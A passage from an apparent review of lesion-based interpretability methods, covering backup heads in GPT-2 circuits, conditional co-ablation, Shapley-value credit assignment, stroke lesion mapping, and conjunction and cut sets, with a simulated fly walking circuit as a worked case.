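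### Two blocks in the Greater-Than circuit

Backup also occurs outside attention heads and in tasks other than copying names. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. An earlier study described GPT-2-small's early MLP blocks as mostly a chain, with each block relying on those before it. In such a chain, losing an early block also disables part of the later ones, so pairs of blocks should have negative interactions.

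Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the first four blocks, numbered 0 to 3, by holding them at their average outputs on sentences whose first year ends in 01. The score was the average logit of the correct endings minus that of the incorrect ones. Lesioning block 1 cost 0.374, lesioning block 2 cost 0.517, and lesioning both cost 1.107. The interaction is

1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = +0.216.

Block 2 also had a positive interaction (+0.134) with block 3. The other four pairs had negative interactions, from −0.039 to −0.391, as expected in a chain. The early blocks therefore mostly form a chain, but block 2 partly compensates for the blocks on either side of it. Using outputs from individual sentences instead of averages changed the sizes of the interactions somewhat but none of their signs.

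Results in larger models are less regular. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, searched for an indirect-object circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model roughly ten times the size of GPT-2-small, and measured a nonzero interaction in only three of five test cases. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines five models that write the wrong plus or minus sign in mathematical answers. No single attention head lowered the lead of the written sign by more than 0.46 logits when lesioned, and no single MLP layer lowered it by more than 0.63, except in a Llama model. Lesioning the identified layers together lowered it by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in three of the five models. That does not establish backup in all three, because the effects of single lesions can add up without any interaction. If five layers each lowered the lead by 0.63 and did not interact, lesioning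 them together would lower it by about 3.2.

### How conditional co-ablation finds backups

Wang and colleagues found the backups by lesioning a group of heads and looking at what had changed. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general procedure, conditional co-ablation. The investigator supplies a set of parts already known to matter (here, the three name movers), and the procedure searches for their backups among the remaining heads:

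1. Run the intact model on a set of sentences and record its scores for all possible next words.
2. Lesion each candidate head alone and measure how much the scores change.
3. Lesion the known parts together and record the scores as a new baseline.
4. With the known parts still lesioned, lesion each candidate as well and measure the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

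The size of a change is the average over sentences of

p₁(v₁ − v̄)² + p₂(v₂ − v̄)² + …,

where vᵢ is the change in word i's score, pᵢ is the word's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely words count most. Raising every score by the same amount counts for nothing, because it leaves the prediction the same.

The subtraction filters out heads that matter equally in both conditions. A backup has a small effect in step 2 and a larger one in step 4, while an idle head has little effect in either. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model cannot always separate a backup from an idle head. Suppose the score is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the known parts are intact and 0 if they are lesioned, and b is the backup's activity. The score equals b when q is 0, but when q is 1 it stays at 1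 however much or little b changes.

The change in a head's effect between the two conditions is exactly the sum of its interactions with the known parts, including those that involve several parts at once. Testing 141 candidates took 283 runs over the sentences, not counting the intact baseline. Measuring only the pairwise interactions with the three name movers would have taken 567.

The procedure ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for single lesions and 50% for guessing. Four of the eight documented backups were among its eight highest-ranked heads. When Gong and colleagues gave the procedure three wrong heads whose loss did similar damage, the 94.1% fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are lost and not only on the amount of damage. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the original figure to 98.3%, and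 the backups kept about 80% of their growth. Normalisation therefore contributes to self-repair here but cannot account for most of it.

This comparison favours the procedure somewhat, because Wang and colleagues also chose the eight backups by what happened after they lesioned the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to make a second list of five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but normally contribute little. Conditional co-ablation ranked these five above other heads 98.3% of the time, compared with 44.4% for single lesions.

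Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the procedure's scores were positively correlated with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues lesioned four known heads together with ten that the procedure had selected. Averaged over model families, this did 6.7 times as much damage as adding ten random heads. The ratio was 6.9 for a method that estimates importance from the intact model alone. Conditional co-ablation is clearly better at finding the known backups in GPT-2-small, but it has not shown a general advantage in finding the heads whose additional removal does the most damage. It also requires somebody to have already found the primary parts.

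### Repair or counterweight?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the parts credited with repair are counterweights, which already oppose another part's signal in the intact model. On their account, a lesion removes that signal and does not switch anything on. Anti-erasure is one example, but they extend the idea to self-repair in general.

The earlier example of anti-erasure, in which a head adds 1 and a neuron subtracts 0.7, shows how easily the two could be confused:

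| | Score | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0.3 | |
| Head lesioned | 0 | 0.3 |
| Neuron lesioned | 1 | −0.7 |
| Both lesioned | 0 | 0.3 |

The interaction is 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = +0.7. A positive interaction is supposed to indicate backup, but this neuron cannot perform any of the head's function. A counterweight and a backup can be told apart by their separate damages. Lesioning a counterweight improves performance in the intact model and has no effect once the head is gone, whereas lesioning a backup does the most damage once the head is gone. The damage of 0.3 from lesioning the head is also correct, since that is the head's net contribution after the neuron responds.

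To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues reduced a signal by degrees instead of deleting it. They used four language models of seven to nine billion parameters that judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a version that differs only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, the core, that carry slightly over half of the effect on the verdict. If a core neuron has activity a on one statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

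(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

A dose λ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it.

An ordinary lesion applies a dose that the experimenter did not choose. For example, if a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles it. For the false statement it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the normal signal. Li and Janson's point about spoofing applies here too.

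Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the verdict at each dose. A part that switches on after a loss should stay flat up to some threshold and then rise. A part with a fixed response to the core should follow a straight line,

contribution = c + γλ,

with a negative slope γ for a counterweight. They fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a contribution varied. Of 81 candidates, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In all four models, a neuron's weights also gave a fair indication of how steep its slope would be. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. In GPT-2-small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

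Other measurements fit this account. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, lesioned heads of the same circuit in designed combinations and tested three interactions between groups. The interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers improved predictions for new combinations the most. Gong and colleagues' data also suggest a graded response. As they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, from full strength to nothing, the average damage from losing one backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, so it is misleading to call these heads "dormant".

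A graded response can still be compensation. Removing the eight backups reduces performance by 0.30 when the name movers are intact and by 1.02 when they are gone. If the backups had only been suppressing the answer, removing them after the name movers would not have reduced performance. The straight-line rule allows for this, because a part with a negative slope can also have a positive c and keep contributing when the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues make a good case that the response was there all along, but the remaining performance still depends on it, even if it is called a counterweight.

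Their evidence also has limits. The main experiments cover one task with a one-word answer, and they chose candidates with vocabulary related to truth or falsity. The doses of ½ and −½ lie between the fitted ones, so the test shows that the response is smooth but cannot rule out a gentle curve. The response levels off beyond complete reversal of the signal.

### Two opposite meanings of "redundancy"

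*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that lesioning a whole group of heads in GPT-2 does far more damage than the sum of the damage from single lesions, and calls this "the signature of redundancy". Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, uses "redundancy" for the opposite result.

Kendiukhov studied Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. The lesions targeted features, which are directions in a layer's activity that a second network had learned to identify. Many of these features correspond to known biological processes. Kendiukhov took eight sets of three features, lesioned the features in each set singly, in pairs and all together, and measured the effects on features in a later layer. In 4,703 of 5,000 cases (94.1%), the joint lesion had a smaller effect than the sum of the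 separate effects. The effects were additive in 290 cases, and the joint effect was larger than the sum in 7. On average, the joint effect was 74% of the sum for pairs and 59% for sets of three.

Kendiukhov uses the label because lesioning a third feature adds almost no effect once two are gone, as if all three had carried the same information. But parts that back each other up interact positively, and nearly all of these interactions are negative.

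*The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses "redundancy" for parts that have the same ability, while Kendiukhov uses it for lesions that have the same effect. A network that stops working when it loses any one part would look highly redundant by Kendiukhov's measure, even though it needs every part.

The Geneformer results do not prove that the features work only together. The experiment measured changes in later features, not performance on a task. If one lesion reduces a later feature almost to zero, a second lesion can hardly reduce it further, so the joint effect will be smaller than the sum of the separate effects even when neither lesioned feature depends on the other.

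### When a few heads really do carry the task

Self-repair does not always hide which parts of a model matter for a task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares lesions on the Greater-Than task in three models with about a billion active parameters. In Pythia 1B, lesioning five heads that a screening test had picked out for the task lowered accuracy by 68.6 percentage points, while every other lesion in the comparison lowered it by less than one point.

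The same screening test was much less successful in the other two models. In OLMo 1B, lesioning the five heads it selected reduced the logit difference by 1.98 but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, because the right answer usually still scored higher. In OLMoE, lesioning the five selected heads lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, less than the 6.0 points lost when eight heads that attend to the previous word were lesioned. The Pythia results alone are good evidence for a small Greater-Than mechanism in that model, but they give no grounds for expecting one in another model of similar size.

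## Lesioning many units at once and dividing the credit

The joint lesions that exposed the backup heads in GPT-2-small worked because researchers had already found the name movers. An investigator without such a starting point can lesion many combinations of units and calculate each unit's contribution from all the results.

### Fitting a contribution to each unit

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, proposed a method of this kind in 2000. It gives each unit i a contribution cᵢ, scaled so that the sizes of all the contributions add up to 1. To predict performance after any set of lesions, one adds up the contributions of the intact units and passes the total through a function f:

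predicted v(S) = f(the sum of cᵢ over all units i in S).

The function f can have any smooth shape as long as it never falls when the total rises. This is less strict than additivity. The best contributions are those that, together with the best f, minimise the average squared error of the predictions over all possible lesions. In practice the investigator uses a sample:

1. Lesion various combinations of units and record performance as a fraction of the intact network's.
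2. Give the units random contributions.
3. Keep the contributions fixed and fit the non-decreasing curve f that best matches the measurements.
4. Keep f fixed and adjust the contributions to reduce the error, in the same way as one trains a single artificial neuron. Rescale them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error stops falling.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues built a network of ten neurons with redundancy, feedback and a pair of neurons that switch on another neuron's response. From 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations, the method predicted performance on a separate test set with a correlation of 0.9978. Single lesions had not revealed the importance of three neurons that compensated for one another. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) calls the method functional contribution analysis and reports that it predicted the effects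 of multiple lesions in the controllers of simulated agents significantly better than single lesions did.

In four of the five four-unit networks, performance depends only on how many units are intact, so the method fits them perfectly with equal contributions of 1/4. These networks differ in f, which is a straight line for the additive network and jumps from 0 to 1 at two, three or four intact units for the other three.

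No set of contributions fits the network that needs "(a and b) or (c and d)". The pairs ab and cd work, so each would need a higher total than the pairs ac and bd, which fail. But the totals for ab and cd add up to the contributions of all four units, and so do the totals for ac and bd, so ab and cd cannot both be higher. The best fit assigns 0.3 each to a and b and 0.2 each to c and d, with an average squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.083 for equal contributions. Swapping the two values gives the same error. The method would therefore rank one pair above the other, and which pair ranked higher could depend on the random starting values.

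*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) gives this lack of a unique answer as a reason to prefer a method based on game theory.

### The Shapley value

In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, applied it to lesions under the name multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The units are the members and the network's performance is what they earn. One starts with every unit lesioned, restores them one at a time in some order, and credits each unit with the change in performance when it returns. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

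φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders R of [v(Sᵢ(R) together with i) − v(Sᵢ(R))].

Here n is the number of units, n! is the number of orders, and Sᵢ(R) is the set of units that come before i in the order R.

The four units in "(a and b) or (c and d)" can be restored in 24 orders. Restoring a makes the network work only if b is already back and c and d are not both back.

| Units restored before a | Number of orders | Change when a returns |
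|---|---|---|
| b | 2 | 1 |
| b and c | 2 | 1 |
| b and d | 2 | 1 |
| Any other set | 18 | 0 |

The Shapley value of a is therefore 6/24, or 1/4.

The case for this rule rests on four axioms, which Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, state as follows (in slightly different words):

- The shares add up to the performance of the whole network, measured from its performance with no units.
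- Two units that make the same difference to every set of other units get equal shares.
- A unit that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If one adds the scores on two tasks together, each unit's share of the combined score is the sum of its shares on the two tasks.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. Its shares add up to the total because the credits along any single order always do, however the units interact, so the sum does not show that the network is additive. Fakhar and Hilgetag call this property of the shares "additivity", which makes it easy to confuse with additivity of the network.

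### Sampling the orders

Twenty units can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and the formula requires the performance of all 2²⁰ (about a million) sets of intact units. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways round this. If the investigator has data on only some sets, a statistical model can predict the rest. If there are too many units, the investigator can average the credits over a random sample of orders.

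Kaufman and colleagues predicted the effects of untested lesions in the worm *C. elegans*. Earlier experimenters had destroyed combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and measured how well the worms moved towards attractive chemicals, but had tested only 31 of the 256 possible combinations. Kaufman and colleagues fitted a model to these scores and used it to predict the missing ones. Depending on the chemical, the model explained 65 to 80% of the variation in scores left out of the fitting. One pair of neurons, called ASH, had a negative share of the credit, meaning that on average the worms did better without it. This agrees with other experiments in which ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals.

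With an artificial network, an experimenter can measure every score that the sampled orders require. For each order, the experimenter removes the units from last to first and records performance after each removal. In the worked example, 1,000 random orders would typically estimate a's share to within about 0.014 of the true value. Each order takes up to n measurements. Zavaglia and colleagues consider the method suitable for up to about 100 elements.

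Dixit and colleagues extended this to the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers contains eight blocks called experts, and the model selects two of them for each word or part of a word. Treating all 256 experts as units and sampling 1,000 orders took just under nine days on one graphics processor. The ranking helped predict the effects of larger lesions. On school mathematics problems, which the intact model solved about 65% of the time, removing the 40 experts with the highest shares in arithmetic reduced accuracy to zero. Removing the 70 with the lowest shares reduced it by only 14%, about as much as removing one of the highest-ranked experts.

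### What the shares leave out

Every unit in all five four-unit networks has a share of 1/4, which can be shown without listing the orders. Suitably relabelling a network's units (swapping the pair ab with the pair cd, for example) leaves the network unchanged, so all four shares must be equal, and they must add up to 1.

Describing a unit's effect completely requires measuring it in every context, meaning with every possible set of the other units intact. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) makes the same point about pathways through a network, where a full account of one among k pathways requires 2ᵏ⁻¹ contexts. With four units there are eight. In the additive network, restoring unit a adds 0.25 in all eight contexts. In the network that needs all four units, it adds 1 only when b, c and d are intact. In each of the other three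 networks it adds 1 in three contexts, though not the same three. The Shapley value is a weighted average over the contexts, and for a it equals 1/4 in all five networks.

Some of the lost information returns if one also calculates how pairs of units interact. Kaufman and colleagues compare the Shapley value of two units treated as a single unit with the value of each when the other is lesioned. Their measure is positive for units that work together, so the version here reverses the sign to match the definition of interaction used so far:

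average interaction of a and b = φ(a with b lesioned) + φ(b with a lesioned) − φ(a and b as one unit).

For the five networks, this gives the following averages:

| What the network needs | Average interaction of a and b | Average interaction of a and c |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0 | 0 |
| All four units | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| (a and b) or (c and d) | −2/3 | +1/3 |
| Any three of the four | 0 | 0 |
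| Any two of the four | 0 | 0 |

This correctly identifies the pairs in the third network but cannot distinguish the last two networks from the additive one. When any three units are enough, either a or b is sufficient while c and d are both intact, giving an interaction of +1. When only one of c and d is intact, both a and b are needed, and the interaction is −1. These cases cancel, so the average is zero.

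A complete description needs all the terms of Ay's Möbius inversion. Kaufman and colleagues calculate these and then discard the small ones. They applied this to five yeast genes involved in repairing DNA after ultraviolet damage. The experimenters had measured survival for 21 of the 32 combinations of missing genes, and a model predicted the others. What remained was the formula

survival ≈ RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1),

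in which each gene counts as 1 if it is intact and 0 if it is missing. One can read a good deal from it. Nothing works without RAD18. RAD24 and ELG1 still help when REV3 is missing, which led Kaufman and colleagues to suggest that they also work with some other DNA-copying enzyme. The fifth gene, CTF18, has a share of 4% but does not appear in the formula, because its contribution is scattered over many small terms.

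Such a formula is possible only if a few terms dominate. In general there are 2ⁿ terms, and calculating them requires measuring performance for all 2ⁿ combinations. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) reduces the computation for a model's input features by storing the terms in a compressed form, but this too requires the terms to have exploitable structure. Even pairs take a lot of computation. The 51 connections in Fakhar and Hilgetag's arcade-playing network form 1,275 pairs, so the two researchers cut the number of sampled orders from 1,000 to 100 to keep the calculation manageable.

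### Tests against a known answer

Testing whether these methods identify the right parts requires a case in which the right parts are known. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, took the real brain injuries of 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 areas, and invented functions that depended on one or two areas. They calculated how each patient would score and applied several methods to the injuries and scores. One common method compares, for each area, patients with and without damage there. Another measures how much worse a statistical model predicts the scores when it has no information about an area. A third estimates Shapley values.

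The table gives the percentage of credit that each method assigned to areas with no role in the function. In the "intact or lost" simulations, an area worked either fully or not at all, and in the graded simulations it worked in proportion to its undamaged tissue.

| Simulated function | One area at a time | Prediction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both areas (intact or lost) | 86% | 0% | 0% |
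| Needs either area (intact or lost) | 86% | 1% | 12% |
| The same, with 10% noise | 86% | 95% | 23% |
| The same, with 50% noise | 86% | 96% | 53% |
| Product of two areas (graded) | 87% | 8% | 18% |
| Average of two areas (graded) | 87% | 9% | 19% |

Zavaglia and colleagues emphasise accuracy, the percentage of areas that a method classifies correctly as contributing or not. That measure can mislead here because only two of the 41 areas matter, so a method that never implicated any area would be 95% accurate. By either measure, the Shapley values did much better than testing one area at a time, though noise made them considerably worse. The comparison also somewhat favours the Shapley and prediction methods, because Zavaglia and colleagues trained these in two or three ways and kept the most accurate results. Nobody could do this with real patients, for whom the right answer is unknown.

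Testing one area at a time fails just as badly when the areas do not interact as when they do. Zavaglia and colleagues call the last function in the table "redundant", but it is additive, because it averages two areas and each always contributes half of its intactness. Even when a function depended on a single area, testing one area at a time wrongly implicated about half of the others.

The trouble arises because a stroke damages the whole territory of the blocked artery, so an area with no role in a function is often damaged together with one that has a role. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, showed that these correlations lead investigators to assign functions to the wrong areas. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, argues that the correlations are the main reason to analyse many areas together, more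 so than the distributed organisation of the brain. In an artificial network, the experimenter chooses what to lesion and can avoid these correlations. Zavaglia and colleagues' results are therefore weaker support for using Shapley values in artificial networks than the large differences in the table suggest.

Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping*, used a simulation to separate the two sources of error. They placed three critical areas, A, B and C, on a grid of 42 by 42 pixels and damaged it with 400 elliptical lesions. Under a simple rule, a lesion caused a deficit if it hit A or B or C, and under a more complex rule, it had to hit "A and (B or C)". The lesions pointed either in random directions or in directions that varied systematically with their location, so that certain places tended to be damaged together. They then tested each pixel separately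 for an association with the deficit. This method found the right areas when the rule was simple and the directions were random, but not when the rule was complex or the directions were systematic. When both complications were present, it produced a highly significant region very different from the real one, and a larger sample would only make the same wrong region more significant.

Under the complex rule, the function survives if A is intact or if B and C both are. Clean lesions of one area at a time would therefore not impair it. The Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, so here they identify all three areas and rank them sensibly.

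Other comparisons favour analysing many areas together only in some respects. *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion-Symptom Mapping Analyses* (Moore, Rorden and colleagues, 2026) reports 384,780 simulated analyses using the scans of 959 stroke survivors. Methods that considered many locations together produced maps that overlapped better with the true region, on a measure that penalises both missed and falsely included tissue. Methods that tested each location separately found the region more often and covered more of it. The choice of method may depend on whether an investigator would rather miss relevant tissue or include irrelevant tissue.

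Evidence from artificial networks with known answers is scarcer. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* describes a system of 24 components in which a model learned from some lesions to predict the effects of others. Increasing the number of paired lesions from 4 to 56, out of 276 possible pairs, cut the model's average error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The model recovered the redundant pairs well but did not reliably recover the complementary ones, whose members contribute only together.

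### Locating a function or dividing the credit?

Keinan and colleagues present their analysis as a way of deducing "causal function localization". This is fair in one respect. If further damage never improves a network's performance, a unit with a Shapley value of zero makes no difference to performance, whichever other units are lesioned. Single lesions cannot establish this. If one unit in such a network receives all the credit, the function depends on that unit alone.

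The guarantee no longer holds when a second lesion can undo the damage from the first, because a unit that the intact network needs can then have a Shapley value of zero. For example, a network of two units might work when both are intact or both are removed, but fail when only one is removed. Restoring a unit first lowers performance by 1 and restoring it second raises performance by 1, so the Shapley value, which averages over the two orders, is zero for both units.

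When a unit gets some but not all of the credit, it is harder to say what its share locates. The Shapley value divides each term in the complete description equally among the units in it. The terms for "(a and b) or (c and d)" are +1 for ab, +1 for cd and −1 for all four units, so a receives 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. But a does nothing without b, and the 1/2 is half of an effect that the two produce together, so the 1/4 does not mean that a performs a quarter of the function. In the yeast formula, the same rule gives RAD18 a share of 0.425, although survival would fall to zero without it.

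Arguably, a fair division should do this. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* uses the example of an orchestra. Each string player has a small Shapley value, because the others usually cover for a missing one, but the section's values can add up to a lot. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility for a concert, but a stranger could not tell from the shares that the string players form a section, and a soloist with a modest part might receive the same share as a violinist.

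Aharonov-Barki and colleagues' measure of localisation has the same weakness. It is 0 when all units contribute equally and 1 when a single unit contributes everything, and they equate 0 with Lashley's equipotentiality, in which any part can do the work of any other. The measure would be 0 for all five four-unit networks, because the units in each have equal Shapley values. But "(a and b) or (c and d)" still works after losing a and b and fails after losing a and c, so it matters which units are lost.

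Shapley values also depend on measurements in which, averaged over all orders, half of the other units are missing. Mixtral could not solve the mathematics problems at all without its 40 highest-ranked experts, so many of the measurements behind its Shapley values presumably came from models that hardly worked. An expert's share can therefore differ a good deal from its importance in the intact model.

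Dixit and colleagues accept much of this. They write that individual contributions cannot reveal whether units depend on each other or overlap, and that their method shows *what* each unit does but not *how*. Even "what" seems too strong, because a share measures an amount of performance and does not describe an operation. Shapley values help researchers decide which units to study or remove, and they find contributors that single lesions miss. To learn that a works with b and not with c, researchers have to go back to the combinations from which the shares were calculated.

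## Conjunction sets: units that do the work only together

Shapley values don't show which units work together, but a list of the minimal sets of units that can perform the function on their own does. For the network that needs "(a and b) or (c and d)", the list is {a, b} and {c, d}, which is enough to work out the effect of every possible lesion.

### What is enough and what is fatal

A conjunction set is a set of units that can perform a function when everything else is lesioned, but fails if it loses any of its members. A minimal cut set is a set of units whose joint loss stops the function, when losing only some of them does not. Both definitions assume that a network either performs the function or fails. If performance varies by degree, the experimenter first has to choose what level counts as performing the function.

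| What the network needs | Conjunction sets | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|---|
| All four units | {a, b, c, d} | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} |
| (a and b) or (c and d) | {a, b}, {c, d} | {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} |
| Any three of the four | The four triples | The six pairs |
| Any two of the four | The six pairs | The four triples |

In the additive network, each unit adds 0.25 to the score, and the lists depend on the pass mark. A pass mark of 1 gives the same lists as the all-four network, 0.75 gives those of the any-three network, and 0.5 gives those of the any-two network.

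The conjunction sets and the minimal cut sets determine each other, provided that extra intact units never impair the function. A lesion stops the function if and only if it removes at least one unit from every conjunction set, because the function survives as long as one of those sets is intact, and only then. For {a, b} and {c, d}, the minimal cut sets are the four cross pairs in the table, which take one unit from each set. Conversely, a set of units is sufficient if and only if it includes at least one unit from every minimal cut set. The only minimal sets that meet this condition for the four cross pairs are {a, b} and {c, d}.

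Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour is the smallest set that overlaps with every cut set, and that the smallest cut set is the smallest set that overlaps with every circuit that reproduces the behaviour.

If extra units can hurt performance, the definition of a conjunction set becomes ambiguous. The earlier network of two units works when both are intact or both are gone. Hadad and colleagues would call the pair locally minimal, because neither unit can be removed alone, but not subset-minimal, because a smaller set (here, no units at all) also suffices. Subset-minimality is the useful sense for a conjunction set, because a network that works with both units gone does not need them together. When extra units never hurt, the two senses coincide.

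### Why single lesions miss so much

Losing one unit stops the function only if that unit is a cut set by itself. If adding units never stops the function, such a unit must belong to every conjunction set. Single lesions therefore identify every unit in the all-four network and none in the other three networks. In the network that needs a and either b or c, the conjunction sets are {a, b} and {a, c}, so single lesions identify only a.

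Lesioning pairs of units reveals the cut sets of two units, and lesioning triples reveals those of three, but the number of lesions to test rises quickly. A network of 100 units has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie described causes with this structure in 1965. When investigators say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they do not mean that it was sufficient for a fire, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or that it was necessary, since an overturned stove could have started one. The short circuit was an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that was *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the fire. Mackie called this an INUS condition, after the initials. In the network that needs "(a and b) or (c and d)", unit a is an INUS condition for success. It is not enough alone, but it is a necessary part of {a, b},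 which is sufficient for success but unnecessary because {c, d} is also sufficient.

Mackie took a set of conditions to be sufficient only against a background of ordinary circumstances, such as oxygen in the house. This answers Lindsay's complaint that no brainstem structure is sufficient for a cry, since a cry also needs lungs, as long as the investigator states the background. In a lesion study, the background includes the input, the output units and whatever values replace the lesioned units.

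For an INUS condition to be the cause on a particular occasion, Mackie also required that no other sufficient set was present. If a second electrical fault and a second pile of rags would have burned the house down anyway, the short circuit does not count as the cause. With all four units intact, both pairs are present, so unit a does not count as the cause either, although it is as much a working part of the network as any other unit.

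### How to search for the sets

Practical methods test only a small selection of the subsets of a network's units. In greedy removal, the experimenter lesions units one at a time, restoring each one only if the function is lost. If the function requires "(a and b) or (c and d)", removing a first is harmless because c and d remain, and so is removing b. Removing either c or d would then destroy the function, so the search ends with {c, d}. If it had begun with c, it would have ended with {a, b}.

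If adding units never hurts performance, one pass always ends with a conjunction set, because a unit that was necessary when tested stays necessary as more units are removed. Without this assumption, the method can stop too early. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three hidden units that all have activity x when the input x lies between 0 and 1. The output adds two of them and subtracts the third, so it equals x + x − x = x. Removing either added unit gives 0 and removing the subtracted one gives 2x, so greedy removal returns all three, even though either added unit alone would be enough.

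An experimenter can also make each lesion depend on the ones before it. Once a is removed, {c, d} is the only conjunction set left, so removing either c or d now stops the function, although removing either one from the intact network did not. Conditional co-ablation searched similarly for backup heads in GPT-2, but it needed a good first lesion.

Hadad and colleagues also work backwards from the cut sets. They lesion single units, then pairs, then triples, and record which lesions are fatal. After each round they calculate the smallest set of units that overlaps with every fatal lesion so far, and test whether it can perform the function. In the any-two network, no lesion of one or two units is fatal, but all four triples are. The smallest set that overlaps with every triple has two units, such as {a, b}, and it passes the test. Even if a candidate fails, its size is a lower limit on the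 size of any sufficient set. On small image classifiers, greedy removal sometimes found circuits whose size equalled this limit, which proves that no smaller circuit meets the same standard.

Grouping units into clusters before lesioning them greatly reduces the number of tests, since ten clusters have only 1,024 subsets. But each conjunction set has to stay within one cluster. For example, a network might be able to do a task with either units a and b together or units c and d together. If an experimenter groups them as {a, b} and {c, d}, lesions will show that either cluster is enough. If the clusters are {a, c} and {b, d}, the network fails when either is removed, so it appears to need both.

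*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* judges whether a cluster is a functional group by the overall drop in accuracy when it is lesioned and by its coherence, which is the difference between the largest and smallest drops for individual classes of picture. A cluster has a coherence of zero if lesioning it lowers accuracy by five points on every class, and a coherence of 40 if lesioning it lowers accuracy by 40 points on one class and leaves the rest unchanged. Both figures tend to grow with the number of units lesioned, so they need to be compared with those for random groups of the same size. Even a cluster that passes could include idle units or depend on units in another cluster, and neither measure tests whether the cluster can do anything alone.

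### Three neurons in a simulated fly

In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) searched for sufficient sets in simulations wired like the nervous system of a fly. Their main test case was a published 4,604-neuron model of walking. Pugliese and colleagues had already reduced it to 148 neurons: one that receives the command to walk, 144 motor neurons, and three interneurons numbered 277, 617 and 1167. Mahdavi and colleagues always kept the command neuron and the motor neurons, because a search that was free to remove them could remove the task along with the network.

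They tested sets of the remaining neurons on 32 random parameter settings that they had not used in the search. The loss below is the average drop in a 0-to-1 score for rhythmic activity in the motor neurons.

| Interneurons kept | Average loss | Settings in which the model still walked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| Any one or two of 277, 617 and 1167 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| 277, 617 and 1167 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
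| 277, 617 and 86 | 0.078 | 31 of 32 |
| 277, 617, 1167 and 86 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |

The set {277, 617, 1167} meets the definition of a conjunction set, given the neurons the experimenters always kept. Each of the three has a twin of the same cell type on the other side of the body, but swapping a neuron for its twin did as much harm as removing it. Adding 73 random neurons to the three made little difference, and random sets of the same size without the three always failed. This is about as clear as a lesion result can be, although nobody has tested all of the roughly 14.8 billion other sets of three.

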